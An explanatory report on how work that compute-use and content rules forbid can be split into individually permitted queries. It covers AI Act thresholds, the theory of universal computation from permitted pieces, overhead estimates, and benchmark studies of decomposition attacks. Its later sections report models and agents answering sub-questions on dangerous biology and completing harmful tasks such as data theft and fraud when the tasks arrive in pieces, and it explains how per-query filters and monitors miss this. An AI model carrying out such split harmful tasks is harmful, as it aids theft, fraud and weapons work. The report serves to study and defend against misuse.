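# Splitting restricted AI work into permitted queries: what it means for rules on the use of compute

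## What do compute-use rules restrict, and how could splitting defeat them?

A compute-use rule limits what people may do with AI chips or AI models. It can come from a statute, a treaty, a licence, or the terms of a company that rents out chips or sells access to a model. Many of these rules are applied to one request at a time. A customer submits a job or a prompt, and a person or program approves or refuses it. Splitting means dividing work that such a rule forbids into requests that would each be approved, then combining the results. Structuring, a much older tactic in banking, works in a similar way. A customer makes several small deposits so that none reaches the size that triggers a report.

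### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" means processing power. A large computation is usually measured by the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it takes. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. AI models require enormous numbers of operations, so developers run them on AI accelerators, chips that specialise in doing many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, can do about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, one H100 would take about 320 years to do 10^25 operations, and ten thousand would take about twelve days. In practice they would take somewhat longer, because no cluster keeps every chip busy. In a December 2026 note, Our World in Data gave about 9.4 × 10^26 operations as the highest estimate for any notable model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and put growth since 2010 at roughly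 4.3-fold a year.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training usually begins with pre-training on a huge body of text and continues with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which also change the weights. Inference runs the finished model to produce an output, such as a chatbot's reply, without changing the weights. Training and inference can run on the same chips, so an inspector cannot tell which is happening in a building just by counting its chips.

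Here, a query is one request to run a computation of any size. Both a single chatbot prompt and a month-long job on ten thousand chips count as queries.

### Why rules attach to compute

Most people who want to restrict AI would rather write rules about what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) state this preference in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three practical advantages of compute: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Access to algorithms and data is much harder to restrict.

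How well a company can apply a rule depends on what it can observe, which differs between companies that rent out chips and companies that sell access to a model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what chip-renting companies can observe. They know who pays, which hardware the customer ordered and for how many hours, and they can measure power draw and network traffic. From this they can estimate how much compute a large job used and probably tell large-scale pre-training from inference. By design, they typically cannot inspect the customer's code or data. Companies that sell access to a model, by contrast, can read the full text of each request but cannot see what the customer does with the answer.

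### Five things a rule can test

The best-known rule on the size of training runs is in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. Unless it succeeds, it must evaluate the model, assess risks, report incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. These duties make large training runs more burdensome but don't forbid them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

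The EU rule counts cumulative compute, so a developer has to add up pre-training, fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A company therefore gains nothing by breaking one model's training into stages. The rule already applies to a set of queries taken together, at least where one company runs them all and reports them honestly. The figures are the developers' own, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical check on them. Adding up compute is a less reliable safeguard when responsibility passes from one company to another. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model counts as a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

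A size rule can also fail without any splitting. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that a threshold at that level could miss capable models. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

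Rules on type restrict a job according to the kind of computation it involves, most often training or inference. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP but let people keep running existing models, so its restrictions depend on both type and size. Most serious proposals combine criteria in this way.

Other rules apply to a particular model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training stayed below the threshold, and Stan lists restricting access to a model among the Commission's new powers. Such a restriction applies to any job that runs the model, whatever the job's size.

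Content rules apply to what the user asks an AI to make or answer. A common example is an AI company's usage policy, with filters that check each prompt and reply. Some content rules are laws. A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act added several prohibitions, including a ban on AI "nudification" apps. These began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

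Finally, a rule can depend on who the customer is rather than what they compute. Some export controls bar customers with foreign military links from certain services, and AI companies have schemes that give only vetted users access to their models' strongest cyber capabilities. Heim and colleagues think providers could verify the identity of the few customers who rent frontier-scale hardware, but warn that customers can fake much of the information providers now collect.

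A split takes a different form against each of these:

| What the rule tests | What a split would consist of |
|---|---|
| Size | Several jobs, each under the limit |
| Type | Jobs of a permitted type whose outputs together stand in for the forbidden type |
| Model | Parts of the work done on weaker, permitted models |
| Content | Questions that each look ordinary |
| Identity | Requests spread over several approved accounts, all serving somebody who lacks approval |

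For the identity row, one approved go-between is enough to defeat the rule, so spreading the requests over several mostly helps with concealment. Several accounts become essential when a size or content rule applies to each customer's combined activity.

### The problem, stated precisely

Write P for the rule, and suppose that P gives one of two verdicts, pass or refuse, on every query q. Let T be a task that P refuses when somebody submits it whole. A split of T is a series of queries q1, q2, …, qn together with a joining step J, such that:

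- P passes every qi;
- J, applied to the n answers, yields the result of T;
- the user can carry out J without submitting it to anyone for approval.

The user may choose each query after reading the answers to the earlier ones. Nobody applies any test to the set {q1, …, qn}.

The condition on J keeps the problem from being trivial. A user who could do all of T at home would not need the queries, so the interesting cases are those in which J takes far less compute than T. The queries and J together may also take more compute than T alone, and a split that needs a thousand times as much is not a practical threat.

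Many proposed rules are whitelists, which authorise certain queries and forbid all others. (A blacklist forbids only what it names.) The closure of a whitelist is everything that somebody can compute by combining any number of authorised queries with their own resources. If T is in the closure, people can still compute it even though it is not on the list. Keeping T out of the closure is much harder than leaving it off the list.

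Suppose a university computing centre caps every job at 100 units of chip time. A student submits a short animated film that takes 120 units to render, and the centre's software rejects the job. She cuts the film into four equal parts and submits each as a separate job of 30 units. All four are accepted, and she joins the finished clips on her laptop in seconds. The centre has supplied 120 units of work on one film, even though its software applied the 100-unit cap correctly to every job.

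Lowering the cap does not help much. A task of size s under a cap of c needs at least s/c jobs, rounded up, so with a cap of 25 the student submits five jobs of 24 units instead of four larger ones, while every honest user whose work needs 26 is blocked. Capping each user's weekly total works better. If that cap is 100, the student's fourth job would take her from 90 to 120, so the software refuses it. She might then ask a friend to submit two of the four jobs, which leaves each of them at 60. To catch that, the centre needs linkage, meaning evidence that queries from different accounts serve the same party.

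The film is unusually easy to split because no frame depends on any other. A weather simulation is harder to split. Each simulated hour starts from the hour before, so the pieces have to run in order, each passing a saved state to the next. Splitting the map into regions instead would force neighbouring pieces to exchange data constantly. How far a task can be split, and how much extra work that adds, depends first on the task and then on the rule.

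Splitting a job defeats the cap only if the centre meant to limit how much computing each project gets. If the centre just wants to stop one job from clogging the queue, four short jobs are consistent with that aim. Similarly, a rule that checks AI queries one at a time is adequate when a single query does the harm, but splitting can defeat it when the aim is to prevent something that many queries can produce together, such as a trained model or a finished plan.

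### Splitting, disguise and unmonitored chips

The student had two other options. She could have submitted the whole film and declared it as a 90-unit job, hoping that nobody would measure it. This is disguise, where the user misdescribes a query. Or she could have rendered the film on a gaming computer at home, out of the centre's reach, which is the use of unmonitored chips. Discussions of evasion often conflate splitting, disguise and the use of unmonitored chips because all three get the film made, but their remedies have little in common.

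Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four checks. The first is that declared uses of compute are accurate, the second that those uses have the properties the rules require, the third that known data centres run nothing large and undeclared, and the fourth that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A disguised job should fail the first check, and work on hidden chips should fail the fourth. The student's four jobs would pass every check if the rule applied to each job separately, because her declarations are true, each job is within the cap, the centre's records account for every unit, and no hardware is hidden. They would fail only if the required property applied to the four jobs together, and whoever writes the rule decides whether it does.

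The remedy for disguise is to compare the declaration with physical evidence, or to replay the job, which means running it again to see whether it gives the recorded output. Heim and colleagues judge that customers could alter their jobs to make some measurements of power and network traffic misleading, though this would probably reduce performance, but that they could hardly falsify the hours of hardware on their bill.

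Policing unmonitored chips is closer to detection and customs work: tracing sales, watching power use and inspecting buildings. Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. They would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 chips because they calculate that 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

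Neither remedy addresses splitting. Replaying the student's four jobs would only confirm that she had told the truth about each. Adding up her jobs and linking them would be more effective, and some of that needs no access to anyone's code. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. But each provider holds only its own records, so a customer whom one provider refuses can spread the work over several, possibly in different countries.

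An evader can combine methods. Somebody who opens ten accounts under ten false names is both splitting the work and disguising the customer. The split then depends on the disguise, because an investigator who discovers that one person holds the accounts can add up the usage across all ten.

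## Can any computation be built from permitted pieces?

In principle, any computation can be built from permitted pieces if the whitelist permits one operation of the right kind and the user has somewhere to store intermediate results. Logicians proved the basic result more than a century ago, and since 2023 several papers have extended it to language models. A whitelist could still limit large computations because of the extra computing needed to split them up, though this depends heavily on how big the permitted pieces are.

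### One gate is enough

A logic gate takes one or more bits, each 0 or 1, and returns a single bit. The NAND gate (short for "not and") returns 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Suppose a whitelist permits only this operation. A user who feeds the same bit into both inputs gets NOT, which flips the bit. Applying NOT to the output of a NAND gives AND, and applying NOT to both inputs of a NAND gives OR.

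| a | b | NAND(a, b) | NOT a = NAND(a, a) | a AND b = NOT NAND(a, b) | a OR b = NAND(NOT a, NOT b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With NOT, AND and OR, the user can build any truth table. For each row whose output should be 1, they write an AND that is true only in that row, then join these ANDs with OR. For example, "exactly one of a and b" is true in two rows, so it becomes (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b). This works for any number of inputs, although each extra input doubles the table's length. Logicians call a set of operations like this functionally complete, and Henry Sheffer published the proof that NAND alone is functionally complete in 1913.

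Truth tables can also describe arithmetic on binary numbers. Adding two bits and a carry takes nine NANDs, so adding two 16-bit numbers takes about 144. A processor is a large circuit of this kind, with a memory that feeds the circuit's outputs back in as inputs. A whitelist containing only NAND therefore permits, in principle, everything a computer can do, including training an AI model.

Some lists of gates are incomplete, meaning they can't build every computation. AND and OR together can never produce NOT, because in a circuit built only from those two, changing an input from 0 to 1 cannot change the output from 1 to 0. If negation were the forbidden task, a list of AND and OR would prevent it. But adding one item can make an incomplete list complete. IMPLY, a gate that returns 0 only when its first input is 1 and its second is 0, is incomplete by itself. Adding a constant 0 makes it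 complete, since IMPLY(a, 0) is the same as NOT a, and IMPLY(NOT a, b) is the same as a OR b. A reviewer who approved the list one item at a time would be unlikely to object to a constant 0.

### The closure test

Let W be the whitelist and R the operations that the user can perform without approval. The whitelist's closure, C(W, R), is the smallest collection that contains W, R, and whatever results from feeding the outputs of its members into one another. The whitelist is safe only if C(W, R) contains nothing from F, the set of forbidden tasks.

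The test applies to the whole list of permitted operations and to a particular user. The list of AND and OR passes only when that user has no way to flip a bit.

Taken literally, however, the test fails every list. A laptop is a universal computer, so with unlimited time and storage its owner could train a frontier model without submitting a single query. Even the closure of an empty list contains everything. To be useful the test needs a budget: C_B(W, R) is what the user can compute with at most B of money, time and hardware, and a regulator needs F to lie outside it for any B that a real evader might have. Functional completeness concerns the case where B is infinite. (In that case no general procedure can even decide whether a given task is in the closure, a difficulty that returns with filtering.)

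Combining permitted pieces also yields only computations, while some rules protect information. Someone with unlimited NAND operations could run any model whose weights they already had, but the operations would not give them weights that a company keeps on its own servers. The universality argument is therefore weaker against a rule that restricts access to one particular model than against a rule on size or type.

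### Language models as universal machines

The permitted pieces on a realistic whitelist would be prompts to an approved model rather than logic gates. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its context window limits how many it can take in at once. A model with a bounded window that always gives the same answer to the same prompt is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and some computations are impossible for any such machine. Schuurmans (2023) removed this limit in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* by giving the model an external memory.

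The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves one cell left or right. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other if given the right starting tape. Schuurmans chose a universal machine with only 15 states and two symbols.

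The outside memory held the tape, the position of the head and a prompt for each state. A short program fetched the prompt for the current state, inserted the symbol under the head, sent the result to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and stored what the reply specified. Only 29 different cases could arise. Schuurmans tested them all, and the model answered each one correctly. The model was set to always choose the most likely token, so the same prompt always produced the same answer, and a computation of any length would therefore also be correct.

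Schuurmans deliberately limited the short program to little more than matching patterns in text, because a more powerful one might have been universal without any help from the model. The proof assumes that the outside memory can grow without limit. The method did not work with every model he tried, and he could not get reliable answers to prompts of the form "if, then, else".

In this construction, the model receives the same 29 prompts over and over whatever the user is computing, because the task exists only as symbols on a tape in the user's own memory. A company that filters each prompt separately by its content therefore can't learn anything about the task. A stateful monitor, which tracks prompts over time, would at least detect that someone was sending the same 29 unusual prompts millions of times.

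*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) does not use the pattern-matching program. Its memory is one long string of symbols. The model reads the first two symbols, adds one or occasionally two to the end of the string, then moves forward one symbol and repeats. A fixed prompt listed 2,027 rules for what to add, and Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all of them correctly.

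This version needs less from the user's side, but it is very slow. The window only moves forwards, so returning to an earlier symbol means cycling through the whole string. If the string has n symbols, imitating one leftward step of the Turing machine takes 2n calls to the model, and imitating one rightward step takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For a string of 1,000 symbols, a leftward step takes 2,000 calls and a rightward step takes about a billion.

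A later paper, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026), weakens the link between universality and ability. Lewandowski and colleagues reduced the rules to 1,857 and found a prompt with which Llama 4 followed all of them. They then got the same result from untrained networks with random weights, provided the networks were above a certain size. To do this, they trained a separate encoder and decoder to find a code in which the random network's outputs matched the rules. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not make it universal, because it already was.

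Replacing a strong model on a whitelist with a weak one would therefore not remove universality. But if a network of random numbers is also universal, universality is a poor measure of how dangerous a whitelist is.

### One model and a prompt for every program

These three papers tested existing models or networks. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, instead designed a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and proved that it can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt spells out a program for a simple two-tape machine. The transformer writes down each step as it runs the program, and it reconstructs the current contents of the tapes by looking back over what it has written. The system uses 23 distinct tokens. A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine requires on the order of t log t tokens.

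Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand, and their proof assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified attention mechanism and unlimited output length. No commercial model meets all of these conditions. Output length matters especially because a transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate steps cannot even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

Theorists have since relaxed several assumptions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) contains a construction with three-valued weights that writes about one token per Turing-machine step, but the network gets deeper as the permitted run gets longer. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps both the size and the precision of the network fixed. Earlier constructions of that kind needed s tokens for each step,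 where s is the amount of memory the computation uses. Li and Wang reduced this to a small power of s, with an exponent that shrinks as the network gets more layers and attention heads. With a few thousand heads in total, the slowdown is practically constant.

Memory use is harder to reduce. According to a proof in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), a fixed-size transformer can solve the problems that a Turing machine could solve with memory about the size of the transformer's context window. Training a large model means keeping track of billions of changing weights, which is more than current windows hold, so an evader would have to store them elsewhere. Storage is cheap, and 70 billion weights at 16 bits each occupy only 140 gigabytes.

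Software security has a precedent in return-oriented programming, which Hovav Shacham described in 2007. An attacker who cannot introduce new code can still perform arbitrary operations by chaining fragments of code that is already allowed to run on the machine.

### The cost of very small pieces

The universality papers count tokens or calls, and have brought those numbers down, but a rule on compute counts operations, and each token takes a great many of them. The usual estimate, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is about 2N operations per token for a model with N weights, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N per token, because the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. Researchers still count this way. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity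 Disambiguation?* (2026) uses both figures, and counts only the active weights in models that activate only some of them on each token.

For a model with 70 billion weights, 2N is 1.4 × 10^11. Suppose that an evader uses the model as a calculator and that it needs just one token for each arithmetic operation. A training run of 10^25 operations then takes 10^25 tokens:

10^25 tokens × 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token = 1.4 × 10^36 operations.

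Ten thousand H100s could do the original run in twelve days, but they would take about 4.5 billion years to do it this way.

One token per operation is also a low estimate. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) studies how many tokens a transformer needs to follow an ordinary computer program. Writing out a number in a fixed alphabet takes at least one token per bit, up to a constant factor. If numbers have n bits, the paper's most basic construction needs about n^2 tokens for each instruction, or about n if the program never multiplies. This is far fewer than the earlier theorems require, because they go through a Turing machine, which can square the number of steps in the whole program, turning 10^25 into 10^50.

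A smaller model would need less computation, but still far too much to be practical. A model with only a million weights would take two million operations per token, and the ten thousand H100s would need about 64,000 years.

A simpler objection would hold even if the tokens were free. To delegate one addition, the user's computer has to look up two numbers, compose a prompt, send it, read the reply and store the result, which takes longer than adding the numbers locally. The joining step J therefore takes more compute than the task T, and anyone with enough compute to organise 10^25 tiny queries could do the training run on their own machines. The theorems do place forbidden training in the closure of almost any list, but nobody has a reason to train a model this way.

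### Large matrix multiplications

The sums come out very differently if the list permits big pieces. Suppose that it authorises large matrix multiplications, which engineers and scientists need for many ordinary purposes. Training a transformer consists almost entirely of these. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the main cost of a forward pass through one layer as

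24Bsh² + 4Bs²h operations,

where B is the number of text sequences in a batch, s is the length of each in tokens, and h is the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token. Both terms come from matrix multiplications. The backward pass doubles them. Other steps, such as the softmax function that turns attention scores into proportions, cost so little that *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, treats softmax as negligible.

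A user could therefore submit each multiplication as a separate query and do the remaining steps on their own computer. This would add few operations, so the overhead, meaning the number of operations performed per useful operation, would fall from 1.4 × 10^11 to about 1.

The obstacle now is moving the data. Multiplying a batch of Bs tokens by an h-by-h matrix of weights takes 2Bsh² operations. The user sends Bsh numbers and receives Bsh back, and in a large batch the weights add little to this. The provider therefore performs h operations for each number that crosses the connection, and a bigger batch does not improve this ratio.

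A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 64 billion weights. A 10^25-operation run with this model would move about 1.2 × 10^21 numbers, or 2.4 billion terabytes at 16 bits each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 62,000 years to carry them. The user's own share of the work is no longer absurdly large, but it is still substantial. At one operation per number, a gaming computer that does ten trillion operations a second would need about four years.

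Larger pieces need less traffic. If one query can cover a whole layer, the intermediate results inside the layer never leave the provider, and the number of operations per number moved rises from h to 12h + 2s. For sequences of 8,192 tokens, this is about 115,000.

| Permitted piece | Operations spent per useful operation | Useful operations per number moved | Time to move the data for 10^25 useful operations at 10 gigabits per second |
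|---|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation, by a model with 70 billion weights | 1.4 × 10^11 or more | About 1/3 | At least 1.5 billion years |
| One large matrix multiplication | About 1 | About 8,000 | About 62,000 years |
| One whole layer | About 1 | About 115,000 | About 4,400 years |
| Matrix multiplications, with results left on the provider's machines | About 1 | No fixed limit | Potentially very short |

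The last row should worry a regulator most. If customers can leave the output of one job in the provider's storage and use it as the input to the next, they need to send little besides instructions and training data. They have in effect rented an ordinary cluster, and splitting the run into separately approved multiplications adds almost no overhead. So a list that permits matrix multiplication may be a serious obstacle to training or hardly any obstacle, depending on a storage policy that the list might not mention.

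### Four quantities that decide whether a split is practical

Suppose a forbidden task takes C operations when run whole. Split into permitted queries, it takes kC operations in the queries, where k is the overhead factor, plus J operations on the user's own machines. The queries also move D bytes over a connection that carries b bytes per second. The split is practical only if the user can pay for the kC operations, wait D/b seconds for the transfer, and supply enough hardware for the J operations.

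All of these depend on how coarse the permitted pieces are. Very fine pieces make k very large and leave J larger than the task itself. Coarser pieces can bring k close to 1, and then D or J usually limits the user. An item such as "train a model of up to a given size" is coarser still, since each query returns a finished set of weights and the user only has to join several models.

Large training runs are the favourable case for a regulator because they need so many operations and so much data. Rules on content protect against tasks that may need very little of either. A chatbot's answer of a few hundred words is a tiny amount of data, but it can hold expertise that the user could not have worked out at home for any reasonable sum. Joining several such answers may take no more than reading them. For such a task, k is a few extra questions, D is negligible and J is an afternoon's work, so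 a provider cannot rely on the overhead of splitting to prevent it.

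## Do split requests obtain restricted help from AI services?

In most published tests, split requests do obtain restricted help. Models that refuse nearly every forbidden request when it is made whole often answer enough of its parts to give the user much of what they wanted. It is less clear how much those answers add, because many users could do some of the work with a weaker model that refuses nothing. Outside the laboratory, Anthropic has reported two large campaigns on its Claude models that involved splitting, and both also involved deception.

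### Pairing a strong model with a willing one

AI companies train their most capable models to refuse requests for help with things like hacking or weapons. Weaker models without such limits are easy to obtain, because developers publish the weights of many of them and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with a little extra training. A malicious user can therefore get a weaker model to attempt tasks that the most capable models refuse, but it will often fail at them.

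*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that a user with access to both a strong model and a weak one can do better by combining them than by using either alone. The strong model does the parts of the task that are hard but harmless, and the weak model does the parts that are harmful but easy, including putting the results together. The strong model never produces anything it should have refused, so training it to refuse more reliably would not prevent this.

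In one experiment, the user wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw for each of 300 tasks. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on none of the tasks because it almost always refused, and Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded on 2%. Together, the two models succeeded on 43%. Jones and colleagues also made each model do all the parts itself, to check that the gain came from having two models rather than from dividing the work. Llama 2 70B then succeeded on only 3%.

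That pair showed the largest gain. Across the five weak models, adding Opus raised the success rate by between 4 and about 40 percentage points. Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% alone to 31% with Opus. The scores depend on GPT-4's judgement, since no security experts checked the programs. In a separate experiment with image generators, however, the researchers labelled the results by hand, without knowing which method had produced each image. For explicit images in unrealistic settings, the two models together succeeded 30% of the time, and neither alone exceeded 2%.

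### Measuring what the answers reveal together

Jones and colleagues counted each attempt as a success or a failure. But somebody who puts six ordinary questions to a model may end up with a much better idea of a forbidden answer, even though none of the replies contains it. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, proposed a measure for this. Let q be the forbidden question, a* its correct answer, and h everything the user has gathered from the restricted model. The leakage is

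p(a* | h, q) × log [ p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q) ],

where p(a* | q) is the probability that the user gave to the correct answer beforehand, and p(a* | h, q) is the probability they give it afterwards.

A user whose confidence rises from 10% to 90% gains 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the gain is only 0.009 × ln 9, or about 0.02, which seems right for somebody who still has almost no idea. A user who already knew the answer gains nothing. Because h contains all the replies, the measure includes whatever they reveal in combination.

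Glukhov and colleagues tested splitting on 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that safety filters would block. The questions came from WMDP, a public collection used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Small models could send up to six queries to a much larger model behind several filters. On average, splitting obtained more information than PAIR, a standard jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into answering something it would normally refuse), and triggered the filters less often. Splitting kept its advantage even against a model that the researchers had trained to forget dangerous material.

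Splitting also failed when some of the smaller questions made no sense without the context of the original. Others repeated the forbidden question because it asked for a single fact and could not be divided. A content rule should therefore protect an isolated fact better than a conclusion that someone can reach by reasoning from several harmless facts.

The same paper derives what a provider would have to do to limit leakage. If the provider judges each query alone and can guarantee that no answer leaks more than ε, k answers leak at most kε plus a term for what the answers reveal through their connections with one another. Without such connections, that term is zero, and keeping the total leakage from 1,000 answers within 1 would mean allowing each answer only 0.001. With connections, the limit per answer would have to be lower.

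This guarantee would also limit what honest users can learn. Glukhov and colleagues prove that what an honest user learns from an answer is at most ε plus two other quantities. The first is how much of the user's question would remain unsettled if the user knew about the forbidden subject. The second is how much the answer teaches about harmless conclusions. Someone asking about bread loses nothing, since their question has little to do with any weapon. But a vaccine researcher may ask almost the same things as someone who wants to spread a disease, and both quantities could then be small. The guarantee also has to hold whatever a malicious user already believes, which a provider cannot observe.

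### Questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong

An experiment on splitting can be uninformative because the strong model would have answered the whole question anyway, or because the weak model could have answered it without the strong one's help. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found both problems in earlier tests. For instance, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing. The researchers therefore built a new set of questions, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

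The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, then applied three filters. First, three strong models that would answer the questions had to agree on an answer, which became the official one. Second, a safety-trained Claude model had to refuse the question. Third, two weaker models had to get it wrong in at least four runs out of five. Of the 4,042 biology questions that passed the first filter, 1,227 passed the second and 50 remained at the end. The same process yielded 15 cybersecurity questions.

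The simulated user had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and could make up to twelve calls to a strong model for each question. The results for biology, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Splitting, earlier method | Splitting, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
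| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Splitting made the most difference with GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused most often. It added little with models that answered most questions anyway, and jailbreaks did better on those models.

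The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% for GPT-5 overstates the gain, though, because a refusal scores zero, while guessing at random among four options scores 25%. The fairer baseline is the 28% to 33% that Qwen2.5-7B got when it did everything itself, including answering the smaller questions. Compared with that, GPT-5's answers added between 12 and 23 points. This is still a substantial gain, on questions that the researchers had chosen because Qwen2.5-7B usually got them wrong.

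Splitting also often failed to get answers. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the smaller questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. The improved method suggests that a more skilful user might get more answers.

Splitting also lowered the score on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model would answer directly. Dividing a question loses some of its context, and the weak model has to assemble the replies correctly. A malicious user accepts the lower quality only because the strong model would otherwise refuse. Splitting helped less on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them.

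The answers counted as correct are a consensus among models, which could be wrong. Choosing the right option in a question about a dangerous procedure is also much easier than carrying out the procedure, so these percentages do not measure the chance of a successful attack.

### The user's own model

Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with stronger open models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-5 as the restricted model, Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 68% alone to 78%. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5's help, though a Qwen3 model had helped set the official answers, which may have raised its scores. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71%, but it started low partly because of its own refusals. A user who removed those refusals would probably have gained less from GPT-5.

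Jones and colleagues found that combinations tend to succeed more often when the weak model is better. The two findings are compatible because improving the user's own weak model raises the total success rate while reducing the share of successes that depends on the restricted model. If open models become good enough for a task, a provider that prevented splitting completely would still deny the user very little.

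That point comes later for some tasks than for others. Brown and colleagues note that a restricted service can still help somebody who has an equally good model of their own, because the service may run a hundred times faster or have access to better tools and private data. Long tasks also require more than knowledge. A model that can pass a biology test may still be unable to work through a dozen steps in unfamiliar software, which is the kind of work agents are built to do.

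### Agents

An agent is a model that can use software to carry out a task, for instance by running commands or editing a database. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents on DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks such as stealing data, falsifying records and committing financial fraud. The agents worked in a simulated company with a code repository, a database, file storage and a chat system. Each agent received every task once whole and once split into pieces, six on average. The researchers wiped the agent's conversation history after each piece, as if the pieces came from different accounts.

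They counted a task as complete only if every required change had happened. About three quarters of the checks were automatic tests of the company's systems, so this measure of success is more reliable than GPT-4's assessment of a program.

| Agent | Refused whole task | Completed whole task | Refused at least one piece | Completed task in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
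| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0% | 9% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 3% | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 0% | 17% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 0% | 15% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 16% | 2% | 32% |

As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the unsplit tasks to a small Llama model that had been modified not to refuse requests. It attempted all of them without refusing but completed none. The tasks therefore needed a capable agent, and a user with only that model would have gained a great deal from splitting them.

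The user also had to do almost no work to combine the pieces, because the results of each one were stored in the company's systems and available to the next. Stored outputs similarly make it easy to split a training run into matrix multiplications.

The table suggests that the older findings still hold for models released in 2026, though less strongly for the flagships. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused pieces more than twice as often as their smaller counterparts, and completed fewer tasks. Safety training deserves only part of the credit, since refusals account for only about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on split tasks and a quarter of Claude Opus 5's. In the rest, the agent tried and made errors, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. More capable successors may make fewer of those errors, and their completion rates would then rise unless they also refused more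 pieces. The researchers ran each of the larger models only once, so small differences between them mean little.

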